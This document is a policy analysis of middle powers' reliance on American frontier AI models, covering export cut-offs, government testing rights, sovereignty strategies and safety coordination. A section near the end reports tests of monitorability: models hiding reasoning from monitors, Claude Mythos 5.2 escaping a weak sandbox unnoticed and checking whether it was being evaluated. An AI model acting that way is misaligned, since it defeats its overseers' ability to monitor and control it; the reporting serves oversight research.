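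On 9 October, Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. This was a change for an administration that had rejected binding safety requirements. The task force's chair is Jay Clayton, the US Director of National Intelligence, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. His role could help allies, since his agencies already exchange secret reports with the Five Eyes, but it could also lead to incident reports being classified and reaching fewer people. Reuters did not mention any duty to notify the country where the harm occurred.

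Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require essential services such as health, energy and water to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and would extend the rules to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. Butcher reports that in October Narayan was preparing amendments to tighten the rules on how operators of critical infrastructure report AI-related breaches. If an AI agent broke into a water company, the company would have to tell the British government, but it might not know that an agent was responsible. A developer in San Francisco that did know would not have to report the attack merely because it had trained the model.

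### The European Union's right to test

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires a company whose model poses systemic risk to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Unlike Britain, the Commission also has a legal right to examine models under the Act.

The Commission normally starts by requesting documents. Under Article 91, it can ask a developer for the technical documentation it must keep, the results of its safety tests and any other information needed to check compliance. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model if the answers are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can require access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means, and can appoint outside experts to carry out the tests. It must give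 its legal basis and reasons, and set a deadline. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, about a month before Anthropic released Mythos 5.1. It is unclear whether the AI Office has yet demanded access to a model under Article 92. The procedure usually begins with an exchange of documents, and by December there had been little time for it.

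The AI Act would probably not have given Europe early access to Mythos 5.1 in any case, because Anthropic was not selling the model in the EU. The same was true of Mythos Preview in the spring. The AI Office might be able to argue that the Act covers a restricted model if it shares its weights with one on public sale, as Mythos 5 did with Fable 5. The Act regulates models as well as the products built on them, so selling Fable 5 in the EU arguably brought the underlying model under the Commission's authority. Anthropic could answer that a version with different safeguards, which it never offered in Europe, was a different model under the Act. No court has ruled on the question.

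A worse problem would arise if the US Commerce Department forbade a developer to give foreigners access while the Commission required it to. The company would have to break one order or the other. It might avoid this by withdrawing the model from Europe, but then European customers would lose it too.

The Commission's right also serves a different purpose from the UK institute's arrangement. The AI Office tests models to enforce the Act and investigate systemic risks, mostly after they reach the market. Germany's cyber agency could not use Article 92 to obtain a model for searching German hospitals' systems. The British testers have often seen a model weeks earlier than a regulator would, but one request from the White House can end that advantage.

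### British proposals for a legal right

In January 2025 the British government agreed with a parliamentary committee that AI needed its own law, and promised to consult soon on binding rules for companies developing the most powerful models (SCL, *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, 2025). By July its emphasis had shifted. When an MP asked whether the institute would get statutory powers, a minister replied that the government believed regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use (Clark, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

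That approach suits a faulty diagnostic tool in a hospital, which the health regulator can inspect, but it does not help an institute that wants to examine a model before anyone in Britain uses it. Narayan (2026) told another committee in a letter dated 23 September 2026, the day before the Politico report, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", but he did not commit it to any of them.

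That committee, which covers business and science, heard from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind on 13 October about how they work with the institute. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic had just told it why they left over safety (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). Five weeks later, the committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in British AI law, including no statutory powers to obtain models, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to halt a release. The MPs concluded that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, or action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

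The September episode supports their diagnosis, but a British access law would not necessarily have prevented it. Such a law could penalise a company for selling a model in Britain without submitting it for testing, but Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 in Britain, so there would have been no sale to penalise. A law would help more with models that developers want to sell widely, such as Opus 5.5. It would also allow a company that wanted to cooperate to tell Washington that it was legally required to do so, which it cannot say under a voluntary memorandum.

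The Labour MP Alex Sobel made a more drastic proposal. According to Jones, his private member's bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, would ban building superintelligent AI in Britain and require ministers to monitor and limit work that might lead to it. Few private members' bills become law without government support, and most of the work that worries this bill's sponsors takes place in America.

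### The letter to the prime minister

On 29 November the institute's two directors wrote to Andy Burnham, who had the letter published the next day (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They warned that AI companies were now using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They did not know how far it would go, or whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without any human involvement. Burnham read two passages from the letter to a committee of MPs (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). In the second, the directors wrote that they believed capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, but that they "remain highly uncertain" about this. They also told him that current safety methods have "significant limitations"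 and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

These judgements carry more weight than most warnings of this kind because they come from people who have tested many frontier models. But the quoted passages contain no measurements, and the directors express considerable uncertainty. The access that Britain had just regained also does not address their main worry. An institute that receives a model a few weeks before release can measure what the finished model does, but it cannot see how the developer used earlier models to design and train it, or how the company is using a stronger model that may never go on sale. The MPs' committee had listed controls on this internal use as another of its ten gaps.

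Burnham seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. He proposed four principles: people must be able to control AI systems and intervene when they go wrong, developers must disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts must be able to check how developers manage the risks, and AI should serve the public good. He told the MPs that the experts could be "embedded within the AI labs". A government would learn much more that way than from pre-deployment testing, but it would need far more trust from the companies, and probably from Washington, which in September had not wanted the British to see even finished models until its own testers were done. Liam Byrne, the chair of the business and science committee, replied that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

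Burnham wants to turn the principles into an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", while Britain holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The institute is to publish details of new standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries. This could help governments that have never had a model to test, if developers keep giving the institute models.

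At home, Burnham pointed to a recent cyberattack on Britain's work and pensions department, whose speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI. He told MPs that more AI-assisted attacks had been reported to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined, although some of that rise may come from organisations getting better at recognising them. The latest budget had added £500 million for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Burnham asked the AI companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluations by the institute, but he did not announce a law requiring them to accept.

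## The strategies proposed: secure the supply, build, pool resources or fall back on open models

At the end of 2026, most allied governments could use a frontier model only while a company was willing to supply it and Washington did not object. Analysts disagreed about whether allies should bargain for better terms, build their own models alone or together, or keep a downloaded model ready in case they lost their supplier. A country can combine several of these strategies, but they compete for money, and a government that talks about replacing American models may find it harder to get favourable treatment as a customer.

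### Managed dependence

Managed dependence means accepting reliance on foreign frontier models while negotiating terms that make a cut-off less likely or less damaging. The most detailed plan is in Merchant's *Sovereignty through managed dependence* (2026), published by the United States Studies Centre. She argues that Australia cannot build a frontier model but has wrongly taken access to one for granted. She also thinks Australians confuse hosting a data centre with controlling it. The government's A$2 billion Top Secret cloud, due in 2027, will be in Australia, but Amazon's cloud company will operate it and Australia has no other platform at that classification.

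Merchant wants Australia to secure models as capable as those Americans use at home, and enough American-run computing power in Australia for sensitive work. She proposes three sets of negotiations:

- **The US government** would exempt Australia from export controls on frontier models, as part of the Technology Prosperity Deal that the two countries agreed to develop in October 2025. Merchant's precedent is the easing of American export rules for AUKUS.
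- **Developers** would promise new models on time and at full capability, including on classified networks, and accept a price ceiling for Australian businesses.
- **Cloud companies** would get planning approval and grid connections for data centres only if they made commitments on capacity, continuity and price. In practice, they would have to reserve some of their computing power for sensitive Australian uses.

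She expects such agreements to last only while the United States benefits from them, so she also wants Australia to become harder to replace. One way is to produce gallium, a metal used in some chips. China produces about 98% of it and banned exports in December 2024. A planned plant at Wagerup, in Western Australia, would supply about 32% of the non-Chinese gallium that Merchant projects for 2028–29, and a second plant at Pinjarra would raise Australia's share to 55%. These figures assume that every announced plant opens on time and runs at full capacity.

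Australia can also offer land and sunlight. Data centres in Virginia wait four to seven years for a grid connection, and Merchant wants American companies to train their next models in Australia instead. She would not threaten to withhold gallium or land, because doing so would damage the trust that makes Australia an attractive partner.

The main objection comes from *To maintain access to frontier AI, decide where independence matters most* (2026), published in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's The Strategist three days after the June directive. It points out that access fails all at once rather than gradually, and argues that minerals and land, though valuable, do not compel anyone to supply a model. It concludes that Australia should decide which capabilities it must control and build those at home.

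Merchant concedes that Australia might not prevail if American and Australian law conflicted over a data centre, but she thinks the alternative is worse. The most detailed Australian proposal for government-owned "AI factories" would cost A$4.5–5 billion over five years, and she expects that money to buy only a model well behind the frontier. Australia would need such a model only when Washington restricted the best ones, and it would then be too weak to replace them.

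She is probably right about the frontier, but minerals give leverage only slowly. They might help Australia get onto a list of exempt countries before an order like June's, but they would do little when the order was issued. Joining Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain effort, also did not get the EU access to Mythos 5.

The United States Studies Centre had earlier made a more modest proposal. Washington would reserve the most powerful models for security agencies and vetted organisations, including those in allied countries. Independent experts would examine any reported jailbreak, so that the government would block a model only on evidence that others could check.

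### Trading computing power for equal access

Anton Leicht, whose essay on importing AI compared the dangers of dependence, proposes a narrower deal, which he explained to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on AI. A country would help a developer open a large data centre quickly, because developers are short of machines to run their models for customers. In return, the developer would promise in writing to sell in the host country any model it sells in the United States.

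Leicht thinks a country would have to offer about a gigawatt of capacity within one to two years. Speed matters to the companies because idle investments are expensive. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that a one-year delay would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life. Few allies can build that fast, so a host would probably have to relax planning rules or let a data centre connect to the grid ahead of others in the queue. He expects the companies to pay for the buildings, which would leave the host to deal with the political backlash.

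He prefers deals with companies because Washington can reopen an agreement over something unrelated. He says that American negotiators brought food standards into talks on Britain's Technology Prosperity Deal. But his other example from the same deal counts against his advice, because a company, OpenAI, backed away from a data-centre project in Britain, citing copyright rules and energy prices. When he gave the interview in June 2026, no country had obtained the kind of promise he describes.

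### Would a company's promise survive a government order?

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) note in *Sovereign by necessity?* that users in allied countries had no contractual remedy when they lost access to Anthropic's models after 12 June. A better contract might have given them a refund or help in moving to another model, but it could not have kept the models running in London or Canberra, because no contract could require the company to break American law.

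Leicht thinks the promise would help before an order is issued. If Anthropic had data centres in five allied countries and risked defaulting on its agreements with all of them, it would have a strong reason to lobby for an exemption, as would Nvidia, which sells the chips. His interviewer, Tom Reed, doubted this would be enough. He cited a Wired report that the June order was partly a response to Anthropic giving Mythos to SK Telecom, a company in allied South Korea that officials alleged had ties to China.

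Leicht replied that nobody could use Fable 5 then, including Americans, so Anthropic would not have broken a promise of equal access. He also argued that Washington has little security reason to deny allies a model that any American business can buy without serious checks. Fable 5 soon came back for customers worldwide on the same day, which supported his argument. But Washington restored Mythos 5 to approved American organisations first, and allies had to wait.

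For restricted models, he thinks computing power matters less than agreed security standards, which would cover how foreign agencies and companies protect their systems and what ties they have to China. A computing deal could therefore secure the products that ordinary businesses buy, but a cyber agency that wanted Mythos 5 would still have to satisfy the US government.

Two arrangements would give more protection than a promise to keep a service running. A developer could install a model's weights on a secure allied network, where nobody could switch the model off remotely, though an order from Washington could still stop updates. The US government could instead write an exemption for allies into its rules, as Merchant proposes. This would bind officials more than a company's promise does, but the last such exemption, in the AI Diffusion Rule, lasted four months before the next administration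 abandoned it.

### National and regional models

The June order made independence popular with politicians who disagree on most other issues. *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026) lists Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands among those who called for it. Under the usual proposal, a government funds a domestic developer, helps it get computing power and buys its products. No foreign company can then withdraw the model, although most of the chips it runs on are still American.

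Canada relies on Cohere for this. The government has an agreement to use the company's tools and, according to RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, a £1.1 billion strategy to expand domestic computing power. Merchant thinks Cohere and France's Mistral are falling further behind the frontier and turning towards selling software to businesses. This can be a sensible choice, and a Cohere model may serve a Canadian ministry well for summarising files. But Canada's cyber centre used Anthropic's Mythos to look for flaws in government systems.

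The EU is trying to create demand as well as supply. On 3 June 2026 the European Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act, which would have public bodies consider criteria other than price when buying cloud and AI services. Brookings calls it a small step that may not change many purchases. The public commitment to the EU's planned gigafactories has shrunk from the €20 billion the Commission spoke of in February 2025 to at most €10 billion in the July 2026 tender. The first sites should open around mid-2028.

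The United States Studies Centre accepts that investing in national models gives countries more choice, a backup supplier and a more skilled workforce, even when the models are not the best. But it finds that France, the United Arab Emirates, Japan, South Korea, India and Switzerland have spent billions without matching the leading American or Chinese models.

Leicht worries that these projects fail slowly. A minister who has put several hundred million into a national developer hears that the project is going well and waits another year before negotiating with the Americans. The government may then protect its investment by making its own offices use the inferior product, which could lead a cyber agency to miss an intrusion. Leicht writes that French civil servants spend the first five minutes of meetings trying to log into a domestic substitute for Zoom, then give up and use the telephone.

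Still, he would keep developers such as Mistral going with limited support, perhaps as a joint fallback for European allies if they lost access to frontier models. This is closer to what those developers' supporters want than his tone suggests. The practical disagreement is over whether a government should require its agencies to use the national model every day.

### Pooling resources among middle powers

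If no middle power can afford to develop frontier models alone, several might be able to do so together. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) estimates that a joint project would cost about $500 billion over four years. More than half, $275–300 billion, would pay for roughly three million Nvidia Blackwell-class chips and the data centres to hold them, which would draw 5–6 gigawatts. Another $25 billion would buy existing companies' staff and technology. He warns that his figures could be well off but trusts their order of magnitude. The total equals about seven months of capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at their rate in the third quarter of 2026.

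Leicht would start with the EU, Canada and Australia. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because Washington could offer each of them data centres and an exemption from export controls to stay out. Each member would irrevocably commit most of its contribution of money, staff and sites in advance, to discourage it from leaving. A company-like body would build the model, and a senior official from each country would deal with the governments.

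He does not expect this to happen. He told 80,000 Hours that no treasury would now pay its share of a project with no clear customers and a high risk of American retaliation. He costed it because he thinks its logic is sound, and anything cheaper a gamble, if the best models give their owners a decisive advantage and the United States remains unreliable. In *The Future's Not Set*, guywj calls the essay the best thing written on the subject but warns that it could become a case for doing nothing, since a government that cannot find $500 billion may decide that smaller efforts are pointless.

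Reed suggested a cheaper option, an allied open-weight model a few months behind the frontier, which the allies could present to Washington as an alternative to Chinese ones. Leicht thought the Americans would object, because any dangerous capability would reach terrorists four months later and American companies would have only four months to sell each model before a free one undercut it. He also doubted that it would save much money, because developing a model independently costs almost as much four months behind the frontier as at it, while copying frontier models is cheaper but requires access that developers increasingly restrict. These are good arguments against relying on such a model to keep up with the United States, but they are weaker against a modest one that governments keep for emergencies.

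Brookings proposes a different kind of pooling, which it calls "modular sovereignty". Countries would share what needs scale, such as large training runs, computing power and testing, but each would control how it used the results. They would concentrate on AI for factories, power grids, hospitals and railways, where American companies are less dominant and buyers care who controls the system. Japan's Noetra project could be the starting point.

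Brookings proposes funding much of this through government purchasing. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year, two hundred times the public money offered for the gigafactories. If governments committed part of that spending in advance and opened their tenders to one another's companies, developers could borrow against the orders. Airbus, the European aircraft maker, began with firm orders and a company responsible for delivering the product. Gaia-X, a European cloud project, had a standards association, little capital and no product, and never produced a rival to the American cloud companies.

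The effort would still need several hundred billion dollars over several years, and Brookings admits that the most plausible funding instruments for Europe and its partners can provide only tens of billions. It would also be slow, since Noetra is targeting around fiscal year 2030 for its robotics model.

Chatham House describes a looser form of pooling, with joint funds for data centres, common purchasing standards and shared research. It values pooling mainly as a defence, because a superpower finds it harder to isolate one member of a group. Smaller groups, such as the Nordic countries, may agree more easily than the whole EU. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) also favours small partnerships in which each country contributes what it does best.

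Washington may not tolerate even this. In August 2026, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter telling partners that they could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The letter, which the department may never have sent, was probably aimed at a Chinese-led AI organisation, but Brookings points out that the wording could also cover a group of allies. Brookings argues that the dependence is mutual, because American AI also needs European, Japanese and Korean equipment and memory chips. It adds that countries which drop every independent project for fear of seeming anti-American will have no strategy left.

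Joint bargaining is the part of pooling that could help a cyber agency soonest. Ten governments negotiating as a group might get better terms from Anthropic than ten separate memoranda have produced, and they would not have to wait for a data centre to be built. However, each government would have to turn down any better offer made to it privately, and Leicht sees the same weakness in the larger project.

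### Several suppliers and an open-weight fallback

A country can buy from several suppliers and keep control where it matters most, which Chatham House calls "hedging". The government requires systems that work with more than one model, sets aside money for a sudden change and negotiates with alternative suppliers in advance. This takes skilled engineers and makes every project more complicated. A second American supplier would have been enough in June, when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed on sale, but it would not help if Washington restricted all American models at once. That is the main reason to keep an open-weight model as well.

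The UK institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives some indication of how much worse such a fallback would be on cyber tasks. It compares two Chinese open-weight models with older closed ones. Testers gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, and ten attempts at "The Last Ones", the simulated company network that requires 32 steps to take over.

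| Open-weight model | Test | Closest closed model | Released how much earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7 months |

The institute estimates that, overall, the best open models trail the frontier by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. They are also cheaper to run. At list prices, one full attempt at the network cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

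The institute warned that this finding did not show whether open models would soon match the leap that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July, did not match it. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 of the network on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, though it finished once in ten attempts. Given 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, it never wrote an exploit that took full control, while the leading models did so for about 20. Barry later estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind.

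A model can succeed where one released a few months earlier fails. On 1 December, the UK institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from a better-defended network with no deliberately built way in. Both Astra models broke in on every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, from the generation OpenAI introduced about ten weeks before Astra, never did.

However, these tests measure the ability to attack. An agency focused on defence may lose less by falling back on an open model, because it mostly needs to find flaws, and Mythos had its clearest lead in exploiting them.

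### The best open models are Chinese

GLM, DeepSeek and Kimi all come from Chinese companies. Fortune (2026) reported that the four most-used models on OpenRouter, a service offering many developers' models, also came from Chinese companies in the week before the June order. An ally that keeps such models in reserve against an American cut-off therefore depends on America's main rival.

An agency that runs an open model's weights on its own machines sends no data to the developer, and the developer cannot alter or withdraw that copy. But the agency cannot rule out a hidden flaw from training, such as a tendency to overlook certain weaknesses in code. The supply of newer versions is also uncertain. Leicht questions whether Chinese companies will keep publishing their best models once other countries depend on them.

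Merchant rules out Chinese models for Australia's national-security work. Woodward and Rogoyski include open-weight models in their strategy as a fallback, along with negotiated guarantees, pooled regional capability and basic security. They find this fallback more capable, but also more politically exposed, than people usually assume. It could also weaken a state's position with Washington, since Merchant expects the United States to offer less to partners that are visibly preparing to leave. The Strategist's *As Trump restricts frontier AI, Australia needs options* gives this risk less weight and recommends hosting American data centres while developing AI with Europe, Japan, South Korea and Canada.

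Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents hacked in July, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the attack, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. But a critic quoted in the article says developers should not publish dangerous capabilities, because a criminal gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can. This is a serious argument against releasing such models, but once the weights are public, attackers will have them whether or not a cyber agency downloads a copy.

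An agency can reduce the remaining risks by keeping the Chinese model on an isolated network, using it only on unclassified code and having staff check what it finds. While the agency still has access to its American model, it could also compare the two models' results to see whether the Chinese one regularly misses a particular kind of flaw.

### Is the newest model worth so much trouble?

Some analysts think this debate overrates frontier models. RUSI argues that for most work in factories, hospitals and shipping, a country gains more by using a good model widely than by having a slightly better one. It proposes that Britain and Canada set up a joint fund for defence AI, buy and test systems together, and exchange staff. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, also think middle powers can lead in adapting AI to their governments and economies, but their strategy relies on frontier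 AI, so these countries would still need a supplier.

Merchant replies that a model good enough for a task in isolation may fail against an opponent with a better one. That is true of some security work, but in cyber defence the difficulty is often fixing flaws. Open-source maintainers, for example, could not keep up with Anthropic's reports in the spring. Woodward and Rogoyski add that the AI-assisted attacks seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses, such as missing updates and default passwords. An agency with a six-month-old model and enough engineers could protect its country better than one with the newest model and a long backlog of fixes.

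Wide use does not make the supply any safer. A hospital system that relies on an American model for every scan would suffer more from a cut-off than one that had barely started using it.

### An illustration: three cyber agencies and an 18-day cut-off

The figures in this example are invented, except for the length of the cut-off. Three national agencies search government software for serious flaws. An agency's staff can confirm 10 flaws a day with a restricted American model, 6 with an open-weight model, 4 with a weaker national model and 1 with no model. The ratio of 10 to 6 roughly matches how far the leading American models and Kimi K3 got through The Last Ones, so it is only a loose guide to finding flaws.

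Agency A has a single American supplier. Agency B uses the same supplier but keeps an open-weight model on its own machines as a fallback. B spends 2% of its working time testing this fallback, so it confirms 9.8 flaws on a normal day instead of 10. Agency C uses only its national model. The US government then cuts off all American models for 18 days, and B needs two of those days to switch to its open-weight model.

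| Agency | Flaws per normal day | Found during the cut-off | Lost compared with 18 normal days | Found in the whole year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: one American supplier | 10 | 18 | 162 | 3,488 |
| B: American supplier, tested open-weight fallback | 9.8 | 98 | 78 | 3,499 |
| C: weaker national model | 4 | 72 | 0 | 1,460 |

C loses nothing during the cut-off, but it finds 6 fewer flaws than A on each of the other 347 days. Cut-offs would have to last about 243 days a year for C's total to match A's. C would do better to use an American model for everyday work and keep the national one in reserve.

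Because B spends time testing its fallback, it finds about 69 fewer flaws than A over the normal days, but it finds 80 more during the cut-off, so it finishes the year only about 11 ahead. If testing took 5% of B's time, B would finish behind A. The fallback might still be worthwhile, because a flaw found during an attack matters more than one found in a quiet month. If B had downloaded the model without testing it and needed 12 days to get it working, it would have found 48 flaws during the cut-off instead of 98.

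The June cut-off was milder than the one in this example, because A could have switched to another American model. The example also counts only flaws found, not those repaired. If each government can repair only 3 flaws a day, all three agencies find more than their engineers can fix, and A's engineers could spend the 18 days working through the backlog.

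## Does dependence help or harm international coordination on AI safety?

A tested fallback protects one country's cyber agency from a cut-off, but governments can deal with a dangerous model that a company trains abroad only by acting together. Dependence on American models may make that cooperation easier or harder, depending partly on the alternative. An ally with access can see more of the models than it could without access. But an ally with its own frontier developer would have something to give up in a negotiation, which no middle power has now.

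### What governments would coordinate

The least demanding kind of coordination is a shared testing method, so that a score means the same in London and Tokyo. The international network of institutes has practised this since 2024. Reuters reported that Britain, as of April 2026, planned to publish best practice on evaluating models at the institutes' July meeting.

Governments could also share findings and reports of incidents. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that on 9 November 2026, governments, researchers and some of the largest AI companies pledged to check leading models for dangerous abilities and to warn one another when something serious goes wrong. The warnings will be hard to compare unless everyone defines an incident the same way. Schwab and colleagues cite research showing that California's law attaches duties to "critical safety incidents", a category with no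 direct counterpart in the EU's AI Act.

Common thresholds would set the point at which a developer must take a particular precaution. Existing laws use different thresholds. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would be above the EU's threshold for presumed systemic risk but below California's for a frontier model. Governments could instead base a common threshold on a capability, such as taking over a simulated company network unaided, but they would first need tests that they all trusted.

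Limits on development would be hardest to agree on, because each party would have to stop or slow valuable work and check that the others had too. In September 2026, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI the next day, according to a statement from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group (Aguirre, 2026, *Statement*). The institute counted 22 countries behind the call.

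### A second check on the developers

Access to models for testing could help coordination by giving the world a non-American check on developers. It would do so only if testers learn things that others would not, publish their findings, and remain independent even though they need permission to test.

The best recent evidence is the UK institute's report of 2 December 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). When a company lets an AI agent work for hours, it often has another model monitor the agent's actions, the reasoning the agent writes down as it plans, or both. The monitor can block an action before it does harm. The report calls a system monitorable to the extent that a monitor can catch it doing something undesirable. It found that many of the properties that make systems monitorable were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

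Ifeng, a Chinese news site, described the main tests. In one, models had to solve mathematics problems without writing out any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models could solve only those that would take up to about 6 minutes. A monitor that reads the reasoning cannot catch a plan that the model never writes down. In another test, researchers told models to leave certain content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, but had trouble sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. The institute gave no figures for how often this happens in ordinary use.

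The most worrying result came from a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach. The monitor could see only the agent's actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 refused to try to escape in 64% of runs. When it tried, it got out without setting off an alarm 45% of the time, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It therefore escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

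UK AISI had predicted some of this in May. Its *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* introduced a report that drew on 25 expert interviews. The test conditions suggest which findings needed privileged access.

| Finding | Did it need privileged access? |
|---|---|
| Oversight may become harder (May forecast) | No, the institute interviewed experts |
| Models solve harder problems without written reasoning | Only before release; a customer could try something similar later if the developer lets users turn the reasoning off |
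| Models have more control over what they write in their reasoning | Probably, because developers often show customers only a summary of the reasoning |
| Mythos 5.2 escaped a weak sandbox unnoticed | Yes, the institute had a pre-release version with the safeguards off |
| Mythos 5.2 considered whether someone was evaluating it in 96% of runs of one pre-release test | Yes, testers needed the unreleased model and its reasoning |

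The Mythos 5.2 results also give the clearest public sign that Anthropic resumed early access after Washington's reversal in October.

The overall trend was already known, though. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published three weeks earlier, examined how well models reason without writing anything down and how well they control what they write. It called these measures imperfect but concluded that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. Google DeepMind had also acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon was less monitorable than its predecessors, according to Ifeng.

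The British testers also compared models from several rival companies, some of them before release, which no developer could easily do. Governments can therefore be more confident that the problem isn't peculiar to one company's training. METR, an American non-profit evaluator, also examines models from several companies, so an outside check doesn't have to be foreign. A foreign check would matter most if a developer and the US government both wanted to keep a finding quiet. But while Britain can decide what its testers publish, it has much less say over which models they receive. In September the White House interrupted the institute's supply of models with a request.

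### Fewer developers, fewer parties to an agreement

If most states depend on a few suppliers, an agreement to limit development needs fewer signatures. Ten states that all check on each other have 45 relationships to manage, while two states have one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) relies on similar reasoning, in which a small number of parties would keep the agreement flexible. Under its draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent progress towards superintelligence and would be the first members of its governing council. A middle-power project to build frontier models would add another party with investments to protect.

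So far, the two governments that matter most have not agreed on any limits. They said in May that they would reopen talks on AI safety, which had stopped in 2024, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026). In November their presidents met Russia's in Shenzhen, where, Gideon Rachman wrote in The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026), "Nothing of significance was agreed." In a March paper, Chatham House (2026) attributed the deadlock in AI governance to both countries putting national advantage before cooperation. An agreement between only two parties would be easier to run, but that does not give either government a reason to want one.

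The companies have found it easier to agree. Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) assessed commitments that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and others made in September. Later that month, Trump and executives of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" document at the White House. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, points out that the document leaves audits to the companies' own boards and assigns no public authority to receive reports or impose penalties. A small group can settle terms quickly, but these terms mostly left the companies to supervise themselves.

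With fewer frontier developers, there should also be fewer organisations that can leak a dangerous model or choose to publish one. Allied dependence reduces this risk only slightly, because Chinese developers publish models a few months behind the frontier whether or not Canada or Japan trains its own. It would reduce the risk more if the allies would otherwise build a frontier model together and publish its weights.

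The Lowy Institute sees the concentration itself as the danger. It argues that even a benevolent state with a monopoly on the most advanced AI would leave every other country's sovereignty conditional, so more countries should hold a stake in the industry. It wants Australia to use its minerals and energy to gain one, and to push for a global treaty to share AI's profits. The disagreement is largely about which outcome to fear most. Having few developers looks attractive to those who most fear people losing control of AI, while those who are more afraid of domination by one state would accept a more complicated negotiation to avoid it.

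### Pressing for standards from inside

An ally that tests or buys American models might use its position to press for safer practice. Dependence has not stopped allies from speaking out. Finland and Norway, both NATO members, led the September call for control of frontier AI models, which the Dutch government also published. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) refers to AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities. The leaders also wanted shared incident reporting, according to *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026).

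Governments called for mandatory testing in September, but seven weeks later the companies gave only a pledge. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) also reaffirms a shared interest in AI that is "widely available to all", so governments that feared being cut off got at least a sentence about access into a text on safety.

It is unclear how much credit the allies deserve even for the pledge. According to Aguirre, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face had already told the UN Security Council in September that they wanted common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. The companies may have promised only what they were willing to do anyway.

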